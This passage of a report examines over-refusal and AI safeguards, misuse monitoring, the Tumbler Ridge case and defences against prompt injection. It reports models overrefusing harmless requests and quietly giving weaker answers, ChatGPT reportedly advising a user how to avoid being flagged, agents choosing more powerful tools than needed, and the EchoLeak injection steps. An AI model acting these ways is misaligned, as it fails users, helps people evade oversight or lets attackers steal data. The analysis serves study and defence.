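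There were so few harmful prompts that the gap between Llama's 0.30 per cent and Qwen's 0.16 per cent is about one answer. Nobody adapted the prompts to get past a particular model, and the rates are averages over a fixed list, so Qwen could score well here and still answer a harmful request from a determined user with a jailbreak.

The automated judges are another weakness. The two judges' over-refusal rates for the models were almost perfectly correlated (0.990), but their harmful compliance rates were much less so (0.356). Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate on ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, was 0.11 per cent according to one judge and 1.12 per cent according to the other. One of the researchers reviewed 50 responses on which the judges disagreed and reportedly sided with one judge 47 times and the other 41 times, which is impossible if the judges disagreed in all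 50 cases.

The models were also mostly small, and all are now old. Al Hasan and Biswas left out commercial systems, which often have separate classifiers around the model. Their results show that training can reduce both kinds of error at once, but they don't show how far it can do so in a model that could help with a serious attack.

### Unequal refusals

An average refusal rate can hide large differences between groups. The ToxiGen dataset has about 125,000 harmless statements and as many hateful ones, covering 13 groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61 per cent of the harmless statements overall, but 16.32 per cent of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52 per cent of those that mentioned Latinos. In one example, a user wrote of being proud to be Jewish, and Llama-3-8B refused to respond on the grounds that the content was potentially discriminatory.

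Al Hasan and Biswas also report that models protect disabled people less well from abuse, but their breakdown by group does not show a general pattern. Their clearest case is Airavata, which gave unsafe answers to 8.99 per cent of hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities, compared with 4.22 per cent of hateful prompts overall. In most of the other models, the rate for mental disability was close to or below the model's average. For DeepSeek-R1-7B it was 0.05 per cent, compared with 0.59 per cent for hateful prompts about Jewish people.

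*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* measured which groups models will insult on request. The study used 800 templates for harmful requests, such as an essay arguing that members of some group should not hold senior jobs. It filled each template with each of 41 groups and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-70B.

All three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Among nationalities, Mexicans were consistently near the top for refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French were near the bottom. Transgender people were better protected than other men and women, except in GPT-4o, which showed no significant difference by gender.

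Some of this unevenness may be defensible, since hateful text about a persecuted minority can do more damage than the same text about Canadians. But it also leaves a loophole. The researchers exploited it by asking Llama to adapt abuse of one group to target another that it had refused to insult. Human reviewers judged that about 90 per cent of 500 such attempts succeeded, although they often disagreed about which had failed.

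The two studies suggest that strong protection against abuse can burden the people it is meant to protect. Models are relatively good at refusing requests for abuse aimed at Jewish people, but at least one of them also refuses many harmless messages about being Jewish.

A user's identity can also affect what a model withholds. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) cite earlier work in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 withheld information more often from users who described themselves as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States. Haq and Saldías asked whether a model reacts to what people say about themselves or to how they write.

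The researchers took 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics and asked two open models to complete each one under six conditions. In three conditions, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, he gave no introduction and wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the English of Singapore. One model never refused, so the results on refusals come only from the other, Google's Gemma-3-12B.

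A user who said he was Black was 7.5 percentage points more likely to be refused than one who said he was white. When the user gave no introduction, refusals almost disappeared, including for requests in African American English and Singlish. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", but leaving out the introduction accounts for nearly all of the fall for African American English. Gemma evaded 630 requests when the user said he was Black. Without an introduction, it evaded 95 in standard English, 116 in African American English and 16 in Singlish.

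Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright blocks. In the rest, Gemma usually avoided the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt, which may be due more to the half-finished sentence than to a safety rule. The difference by race remains, because Gemma completed many of the same sentences for one user and not for another. Many chatbots store facts about their users, so someone who mentioned his race once might get worse service for months without knowing why.

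### Filters on the strongest models

The small open models in these studies could do limited damage. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, can do much more, so its filters are strict. When a classifier flags a request about hacking or biology, an older, weaker Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the user receives a notice when this happens.

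Anthropic's own tests suggest that the filters stop many attacks. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 5.4 per cent of its attempts to get help with offensive hacking, compared with 56.6 per cent against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker had 400 turns and could go back and try again after each block. Anthropic described most of the tasks as simple and unlike real hacking.

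Legitimate users soon complained. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, quotes a researcher who said that "even asking for a code review" set off the filters. In the same article, someone at an AI security start-up defended Anthropic, arguing that it is better to start too strict and relax later. After the US government lifted its brief restrictions on the model, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

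If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be harmless. Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and a filter catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 in every 100 blocked requests are harmless.

A provider may still have good reason to run such a filter. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm done by answering a harmful request, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less expected damage than answering if

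p × H > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B / (B + H)

If H is 1,000 times as large as B, the provider should block any request with more than about a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful. This is the reasoning behind the wider "safety margin" that SecurityBrief UK reports for Fable 5, under which the classifiers may block any request that isn't clearly safe.

Anthropic applied the same logic to biology, where H could be a pandemic. Its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic expected many false positives, but it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that blocking one subject let it release the model for everything else. It relaxed the filter in August 2026. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent and that ordinary questions about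 symptoms or lab results now get through far more often.

Critics can accept the formula but dispute its inputs. H should include only the harm that a filter prevents, which is smaller if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* describes GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, as having no guardrails and matching Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on benchmarks. Jeff Crume, an IBM engineer, argues there that filters are still worth having even though determined attackers will get round them.

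B may also be larger than it looks. If a filter blocks a security engineer, a flaw may go unfixed and an attacker may find it. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that biology filters can hold back work that prevents disease. The post describes one researcher's experience, and nobody seems to have measured how much useful research the filters delay. Falling back to an older model lowers B, since most users get an adequate answer, but it helps least with the hardest problems, where people want the strongest model.

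The provider's rules also affect what counts as a false positive. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, reports 60 per cent fewer false positives for cybersecurity. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that lets ordinary users search for software flaws, but not write programs that exploit them.

Filters are harder to challenge when they are hidden. A developer who gets a deliberately weakened answer without a notice may blame their own work, and has no reason to complain. At its launch, Fable 5 also had hidden limits on requests related to AI research. After developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", the company apologised and replaced the hidden limits with visible blocks (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

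### Verified access

If a request doesn't show who is asking, the provider can verify the person. This lowers p for verified users, so the provider can relax the filter only for them. OpenAI launched such a programme in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). It later added tiers for people who authenticate themselves as defenders, and the highest tier came with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to be more useful for security work. The programme is now called Daybreak Access. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists an identity check and hardware security keys among the conditions for individuals.

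In April 2026, Anthropic gave its strongest model to a small group of organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Its wider scheme now has three tiers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
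| Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations only | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

The fictional bank's own security staff could apply for the first tier. If the bank relied on an outside firm to attack its systems, the firm would have to submit its own application and get a second approval to work for clients. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. Anthropic bans some uses in all tiers, including extortion and attacks that destroy data on a large scale, and warns that approved users may still run into false positives.

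An individual applicant must show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, digital IDs, student cards and temporary paper documents. Persona, a contractor, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view them, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy them or use them to train its models.

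These checks affect more than security researchers, because Anthropic may also ask for verification when people use certain features or as part of routine account checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the system turns the selfie into a template of the person's face to compare with the document. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone, so this safeguard against misuse creates a new collection of sensitive data that someone could steal. In February 2026, the chat service Discord chose Persona to check users' ages, but dropped it after users objected.

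Several kinds of people cannot get through, even if their work is legitimate:

- People on Claude's free plan cannot apply, nor can those without an accepted document.
- Independent researchers can reach only the lowest tier, however skilled they are.
- A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers, among other evidence for the second tier.
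- Organisations that cannot let Anthropic retain their data need a special exemption.

In an earlier October version of the page, Anthropic also listed reasons it might refuse an organisation, including a legal environment in which a government could force the organisation to hand over access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies. These are reasonable worries about misuse, but they can exclude a defender because of the country it works in, regardless of its own conduct.

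Verification can be quick for people with a public record. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked one morning and Anthropic verified within three hours. The newsletter suggests that published work and ties to a known organisation probably decided the matter. If so, students and newcomers will find it hardest to qualify, because they need access to build such a record.

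Biologists have had fewer options. Approval for security work does not change the biology filters. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.1, it had set up a separate biology programme with the US government but had not yet opened enrolment to scientists.

### Bans and appeals

A provider can also close a user's account. It usually finds these accounts by scanning what people do with the model, which intrudes on their privacy. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from the 690,000 that Anthropic (2025) reported for the same months a year earlier. The reasons include repeatedly breaking its usage rules, signing up from a country it does not serve, and being under 18.

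Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, equal to about 11 per cent of the number of appeals. The share was about 3 per cent in both halves of 2025, with 1,000 reversals and 35,000 appeals in the first half and 1,700 reversals and 52,000 appeals in the second.

The higher share could mean that Anthropic is making more mistakes, or that it reviews appeals more generously. The number of wrong bans cannot be worked out from it. Applying 11 per cent to all 11.4 million accounts, which gives more than a million mistaken bans, could overstate the number because people who know they broke the rules are less likely to appeal, and many of the accounts may have been fakes that nobody would defend. It could also understate the number, because some innocent people give up without appealing. An independent review of a random sample of bans would give a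 much better estimate.

To appeal, a user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form, which Anthropic's safeguards team reviews. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that replies are taking longer than normal and gives no deadline. Banned users can delete their accounts and usually export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. A member of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can ask for a review, even if their own account is in good standing.

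Applicants whom Anthropic turns down for verified access can try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Anthropic may later narrow or withdraw the access it grants, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

In the EU, the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions might also help a banned user if the ban affects them seriously enough. A freelance programmer who loses the tool they work with has a better case than someone who used it to plan holidays. The rule would rarely help with a single blocked request, and Anthropic's appeals page does not cover those either. A vaccine researcher whose question goes to the older model can reword it or accept the weaker answer.

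## Monitoring users for misuse and protecting their data

The scanning that leads to account bans covers every user's conversations, although hardly any users mean to hurt anyone. They tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and thoughts they would keep from a friend. In 2026, Canadian politicians disputed how much a provider should read and when it should call the police, after a teenager whom OpenAI had banned from ChatGPT eight months earlier carried out a school shooting.

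### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes software that checks what users write and how they behave. It uses tools including classifiers, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. When the software flags something, trained reviewers read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for a closer look.

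If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account and tries to close the person's other accounts and stop them opening new ones. The person can appeal. Staff investigate a small share of cases in depth, rating the risk against structured criteria and consulting mental health and behavioural experts on difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

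| Step | Who sees personal data | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Software | Every user's messages and behaviour |
| Human review | Trained reviewers | The flagged chat, the conversation around it and earlier behaviour |
| Ban and appeal | Staff who enforce the rules | The evidence, and details that could link the person's other accounts |
| In-depth investigation | Investigators, with experts in hard cases | The wider record of the case |
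| Referral | Police, sometimes in more than one country | Whatever the provider sends |
| Retention | Courts, investigators and anyone who breaks in | Whatever the provider has not deleted |

A flag on one message exposes the surrounding conversation to reviewers, who need it to tell a threat from a short story. They also read about people who never used the chatbot, such as the user's parents or classmates. OpenAI says reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential.

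OpenAI's description gives no deadline for deleting flagged conversations. In May 2026, four Canadian privacy regulators finished a joint investigation of ChatGPT that was mainly about training data. They found that OpenAI had launched the product without rules for deleting data, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. The company agreed to adopt a formal retention policy.

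### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI gave its fullest account of the case on 26 February 2026, in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that in June 2025 the automated system had detected an account belonging to the future attacker. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police because it had not found "credible and imminent planning".

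In a statement carried by CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company had already said that it avoids over-enforcement because unannounced police visits can distress people and because reports raise privacy concerns.

On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia (B.C.). She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack injured 27 other people. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police with what it knew.

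After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account and shared it with the police too. The company already had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it had missed her. O'Leary promised to improve the system and to set up a direct contact with Canadian police.

She also wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary did not say exactly when the criteria changed, but she dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force before the shooting, rechecking banned accounts against them might have brought this one up again. O'Leary did not say whether OpenAI did such a recheck.

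BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports Solomon's reply that he had not seen a detailed plan for carrying out the promises. The justice minister threatened legislation. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not reporting the account.

Much of what is publicly known about the chats comes from journalists. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) draws on the chat history and several unnamed sources. It describes repeated conversations about firearms between June 2025 and February 2026, and others about suicide and fantasies of mass shootings. An earlier Mother Jones article reported that OpenAI banned the first account after its owner discussed attacking a real shopping mall. According to Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C.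 attorney general*, that earlier article also described ChatGPT advising her, on her second account, how to avoid being flagged again. If the report about the mall is right, she did name a target on the first account, though that alone does not prove she had a plan.

### What the lawsuits allege

The family of an injured student sued OpenAI in March 2026. Victims and relatives brought seven more cases in April, and staff and students who had been at the school brought 30 in September. The B.C. government filed its own suit on 21 September. The government wants OpenAI to pay public costs such as a new school building, to end some violent conversations automatically and to submit to independent audits, according to Origo's *Kanada pert indított az OpenAI ellen a tragikus iskolai lövöldözés után* (2026), a Hungarian report based on Ars Technica's coverage.

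| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police | OpenAI confirms it |
| The attacker went on using ChatGPT through another account | OpenAI confirms it |
| The safety team recommended a referral and company leaders vetoed it | The plaintiffs allege it, while OpenAI says the chats fell short of its threshold |
| Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, controlled the decision | The plaintiffs allege it and OpenAI denies it |
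| ChatGPT's design reinforced violent thinking | The plaintiffs allege it |
| A referral would have prevented the shooting | Nobody has proved it |

*OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the allegation about the veto and OpenAI's denial of Lehane's role. Falling short of OpenAI's threshold does not settle the legal question, because the company set that threshold itself. A lawyer argues in a Korean column, *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), that a court would have to decide whether the company met the legal standard of care.

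That may take a long time. OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing that they belong in B.C., where the witnesses are. The province responded that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

The two sides have also disagreed over access to the attacker's data. According to the attorney general at the time, quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026), OpenAI gave the logs to the police but refused to share them with the provincial government. On 3 December 2026 a US judge ordered the logs released to the public, with narrow redactions for material such as tactical advice. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports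 that OpenAI had relied on B.C. privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of people's electronic messages.

The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, and that nobody in B.C. had claimed a privacy interest. The person with the most obvious privacy interest had died. The finding about the Act is more worrying for current users, because if other courts agree, conversations with a chatbot may have weaker protection than email.

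### Referrals since the shooting

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and said that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not say which countries received them, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the more flexible criteria are catching more attackers or only leading to more referrals. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing any of these figures.

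OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first six months of 2026. OpenAI's own referrals in three months exceeded both combined, though the comparison is rough because one request may cover several accounts. Who starts the process matters because a government that wants the content of someone's chats normally has to submit legal papers, while no judge checks a voluntary referral before OpenAI sends it.

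OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that referrals help. One, which cites the BBC, is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Police accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities released him on 13 August, after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

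He denies guilt through his lawyer, who also says that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed and left out ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, OpenAI disclosed less personal data but may have made the evidence harder to interpret, because a violent sentence could be a plan or an answer to a question ChatGPT had asked. The referral may have prevented a murder, or it may have put someone who would never have hurt anyone in custody for 54 days. OpenAI presented the case as a success before a court had decided it.

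### Why most flags are wrong

The chance that a flagged person is really planning an attack depends on how rare attackers are. If π is the share of users who are planning one, t the share of those whom the detector catches and f the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags, then

P(planning an attack | flagged) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, of whom 120 are planning an attack. Software that monitors their chats catches 99 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. These rates are invented, and they are generous for software that judges intentions from text. The software would flag 119 attackers and 1.2 million harmless people, so about one flag in 10,000 would be right. For half the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in ten million.

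Human review makes it more likely that a flagged user is an attacker. For example, reviewers might forward 90 per cent of the attackers they see and 2 per cent of the harmless people, and specialist investigators might then refer 90 per cent of those attackers and 1 per cent of those harmless people.

| Stage | Attackers | Harmless people | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
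| After the automated flag | 119 | 1,200,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| After human review | 107 | 24,000 | 1 in 225 |
| Referred to the police | 96 | 240 | 2 in 7 |

Even with these skilled reviewers, the police would investigate 240 harmless people and never hear of 24 attackers. The loss of privacy comes earlier, when staff read the conversations of 1.2 million people who did nothing wrong. At ten minutes each, that is a year's work for about 100 people. All the stages also work from the same text, so a convincing crime novelist may be mistaken for an attacker at every stage, but the table treats the errors at each stage as independent.

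A provider could still argue for reporting far more people, using the rule that justifies strict misuse filters. If a report about a real attacker would avert 1,000 times as much harm as sending police to a harmless person would cause, the threshold for a report is again about a 1 in 1,000 chance of danger. The provider should then report everyone who remains after human review, more than 24,000 people.

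If the police can stop only one attack in ten on the strength of a vague warning, H is 100 times B, the threshold rises to about 1 in 100, and the provider should not report that group. Much of the disagreement over Tumbler Ridge depends on the share of attacks the police can stop after such a warning, which nobody knows. That share is also likely to fall as reports increase, because officers with 24,000 names can spend very little time on each.

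### Should the law require reports?

After the shooting, Canadian ministers considered bringing chatbots under planned online safety laws. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, notes that earlier versions of the bill dealt mainly with social media, while conversations with chatbots are much more intimate.

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposes compulsory reporting on civil liberties grounds. He argues on his blog (2026) that making companies liable for what they fail to report would undermine privacy and encourage them to watch their users more closely. He would rather require companies to be open about what they do. The incentives support his argument, because a company that pays damages for each attacker it misses and nothing for each mistaken report is safest reporting nearly everyone.

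An opinion article in The Tyee (2026) criticizes leaving the decision to companies, arguing that the Tumbler Ridge failure was institutional. Software flagged the account and people reviewed it, but they applied thresholds that no outsider could see or challenge, and OpenAI later changed those thresholds, also in private. On this view, voluntary monitoring subjects the public to surveillance without accountability.

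The Korean column also describes a dilemma for companies. A provider that looks for dangerous conversations may take on more liability than one that doesn't, because it can no longer say it didn't know. Under Korean law, a company that stays silent risks a negligence claim, while one that reports a user risks a dispute over whether the danger was urgent enough to justify disclosing personal data. These risks could push companies to monitor less.

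EU law already favours reporting in serious cases. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they become aware of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. How far this duty covers private chats with an AI system is open to interpretation. The GDPR's recitals also accept that a company can have a legitimate interest in reporting a possible threat to public security in an individual case. Neither law gives a company unlimited permission to read users' chats, and a law ordering it to read them all would have to be necessary and proportionate under the Charter.

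Privacy regulators have been more critical of scanning itself. In 2022 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that an EU proposal to make services search private messages for child abuse material could lead to generalised scanning. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, campaigned against the proposal.

Canadian regulators have looked more closely at how the chatbot uses what it learns about a user, an issue that arises even if a company never reports anyone. Alberta's commissioner, Diane McLeod, asked in an interview with Global News whether there had been manipulation or coercion. B.C.'s commissioner is investigating whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately in its replies, including whether those replies could influence behaviour.

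### Monitoring with less intrusion

Better detectors reduce the conflict between monitoring users and protecting their data without any change in the rules. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. In early tests with partner organisations, it flagged 48 per cent fewer images and still caught the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). If an older tool flagged 1,000 images of which 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520, and wrong flags would fall from 800 to 320. Threats in text are harder to detect, because an attacker and a novelist can write the same violent paragraph, whereas an abusive image is illegal whoever sends it.

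Some measures need no judgement about the individual. OpenAI is limiting the detail ChatGPT gives all users about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. It has also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the accounts of people who do this repeatedly (CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* lists the changes). A mistaken pause is far less harmful than a mistaken police visit, so OpenAI can act on weaker evidence. But a pause offers little protection against a determined attacker, who can open another account or use another chatbot.

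A provider can hide users' names from reviewers. The software replaces the account with a code, and a reviewer sees the flagged passage and a summary of what came before. Another team uses the code to look up the person only if the reviewer finds a real danger. In the worked example, reviewers would dismiss flags on about 1,176,000 harmless people without learning who they were.

The text itself can still identify someone, especially in a small town, where one mention of a school and a family quarrel may be enough. A summary can also leave out the detail that would have changed the decision. To track general trends, such as whether more people are asking about a certain weapon, the provider can count conversations across many users and show staff only the totals, but these will not identify someone who is about to attack a school.

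The provider could delete dismissed flags within days, since it has decided that they show nothing. Choosing how long to keep chats from banned accounts is harder. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so a provider that deleted banned users' chats after 90 days would have had nothing from the first account to give the police or to recheck under new criteria. But a provider that keeps every banned user's chats for years also stores the most private conversations of people it banned by mistake.

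One compromise is for the provider to delete the chats once the time for appeals and rechecks has passed, and keep only a scrambled version of the email address or phone number so that the system recognises the person if they return. This would not catch a banned user who returns with a new address and phone. In referred cases, the provider should keep the whole exchange until the case ends, because a defence may depend on it, as the Brazilian farmer's depends on ChatGPT's half of the conversation.

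A provider's criteria for referring users can be narrow in the harms they cover or in the evidence they require. OpenAI's old threshold required a lot of evidence, and the company now accepts that it was too strict. A provider can require less evidence and still keep the list of harms short, for instance by referring people only over threats to life. A short list matters because a system built to find future killers could just as easily find people who discuss drugs, an abortion or a protest, and governments will ask for that. The Korean column recommends deciding in advance how to judge a threat's detail, target and timing and who makes the decision, then keeping a tamper-proof record of the reasons.

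**Outside audit.** An auditor could read a random sample of flags, bans and referrals and publish how many were justified. This would measure harm to innocent people well but would be a poor way to find missed attackers. In the example, the 1,176,000 flags that reviewers dismiss include about 12 real attackers, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of containing one. To study misses, the auditor would have to start from actual attacks and check whether the provider had seen any warning.

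Auditors also need the power to obtain documents. B.C.'s privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February 2026 for its policies and details of its chatbot's exchanges with the attacker. The company did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the documents. OpenAI has asked B.C.'s Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

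## Limits on what an agent may do

Monitoring is designed to find users who mean harm, but an AI agent can also do harm while working for an honest user, if someone else attacks it by prompt injection. Suppose the fictional bank's agent collects documents from loan applicants, and a fraudster uploads a payslip with a hidden line telling the agent to email the other applicants' files to an outside address. If the agent can only summarise the payslip, the worst it can produce is a misleading summary, but if it can also open the other files and send email, the fraudster may get the files.

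Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data. An attacker who wants money needs only an agent that reads their text and can make payments, so the third ability is better understood as any power to act on the outside world.

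### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers office workers' questions using their emails and files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at Aim Labs reported a flaw in it to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the repair in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. They called the flaw EchoLeak. The data moved as follows:

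1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions meant for the assistant, and the employee does not have to open it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material and gives the model the attacker's email alongside internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It takes sensitive details from the documents and writes them into a web address in its answer.
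4. The address points to an image, so the employee's browser requests it automatically. The request carries the details out of the company.

Willison explains that older attacks of this kind required the user to click a link. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how this one got past a classifier that looks for injected instructions and a safeguard that removes links from answers. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity and that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited it against customers.

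The attacker needed no password, because Copilot already had permission to read the documents. Abdullahi's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers, who argued that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to reach privileged data. Developers and operators can enforce that principle in several ways without relying on the model to recognise an attack.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, an idea computer scientists set out in 1975. The bank's agent might read one applicant's folder at a time and have no access to email. If the software around the model enforces the permissions, a hijacked agent cannot exceed them, however the attacker words the injection. But an agent that pays bills needs permission to make payments, so an attacker can still try to change who gets the money.

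The limit also prevents useful work that the operator did not foresee. For example, an agent confined to one folder cannot detect that the same payslip appears in three applications.

It is often hard to tell which permissions a task needs, since an agent may frequently use a tool it doesn't need. *PRISM* (2026) describes a method that takes tools away and measures how much the agent's chance of finishing the task falls. The method cut the permissions for each role by 78.3 per cent and reduced the share of the system exposed by a compromise from 100 to 15.9 per cent. The agents completed 78.2 per cent of their tasks, though some of the failures would probably have happened with full permissions too.

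Operators cannot leave the choice of tools to the model. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports tests of eleven models. Most of them used a more powerful tool than necessary in a noticeable share of cases, although Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so less than 10 per cent of the time. After a tool failed, many models quickly moved to a more powerful one. An attacker who can make the weaker tool fail might therefore push an agent towards the stronger one.

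### Separating untrusted content from decisions

A different approach lets the agent read a stranger's text but keeps that text from controlling its actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes this approach in CaMeL, a 2025 design that uses two models. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts the values the program needs. Ordinary software then runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it.

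Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. The program extracts the account number and amount from the file and makes the payment. An instruction hidden in the file cannot add a step that emails the user's bank statements, because the planning model never receives it. The instruction can still replace the account number, so the software checks the tags before it pays. The guarantee therefore depends on the rules about tags. A rule strict enough to stop the false account number may also stop the genuine payment, because the genuine number comes from the same file.

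The design is least suited to tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. If a user says "do everything on my to-do list", the planning model cannot write the program without seeing the list, and anyone who can edit the list could be an attacker.

### Removing one of the three abilities

An operator can also build an agent that never has all three abilities at once. For the bank, each choice has a different cost.

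| Ability removed | What the attacker loses | What the bank loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted content | Any way to reach the agent | The agent cannot read applicants' documents |
| Access to private data | Anything worth stealing | The agent cannot compare a payslip with the applicant's account history |
| Sending data or acting | Any way to get data out or change something | The agent drafts letters, but staff have to send them |

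This protection holds even if the attacker fully controls the model, provided the operator has actually removed the ability. Removing it is harder than it looks. In EchoLeak, an image in an answer was enough to send data out, and in the *Silent Egress* tests, data left through network requests while the answer looked normal.

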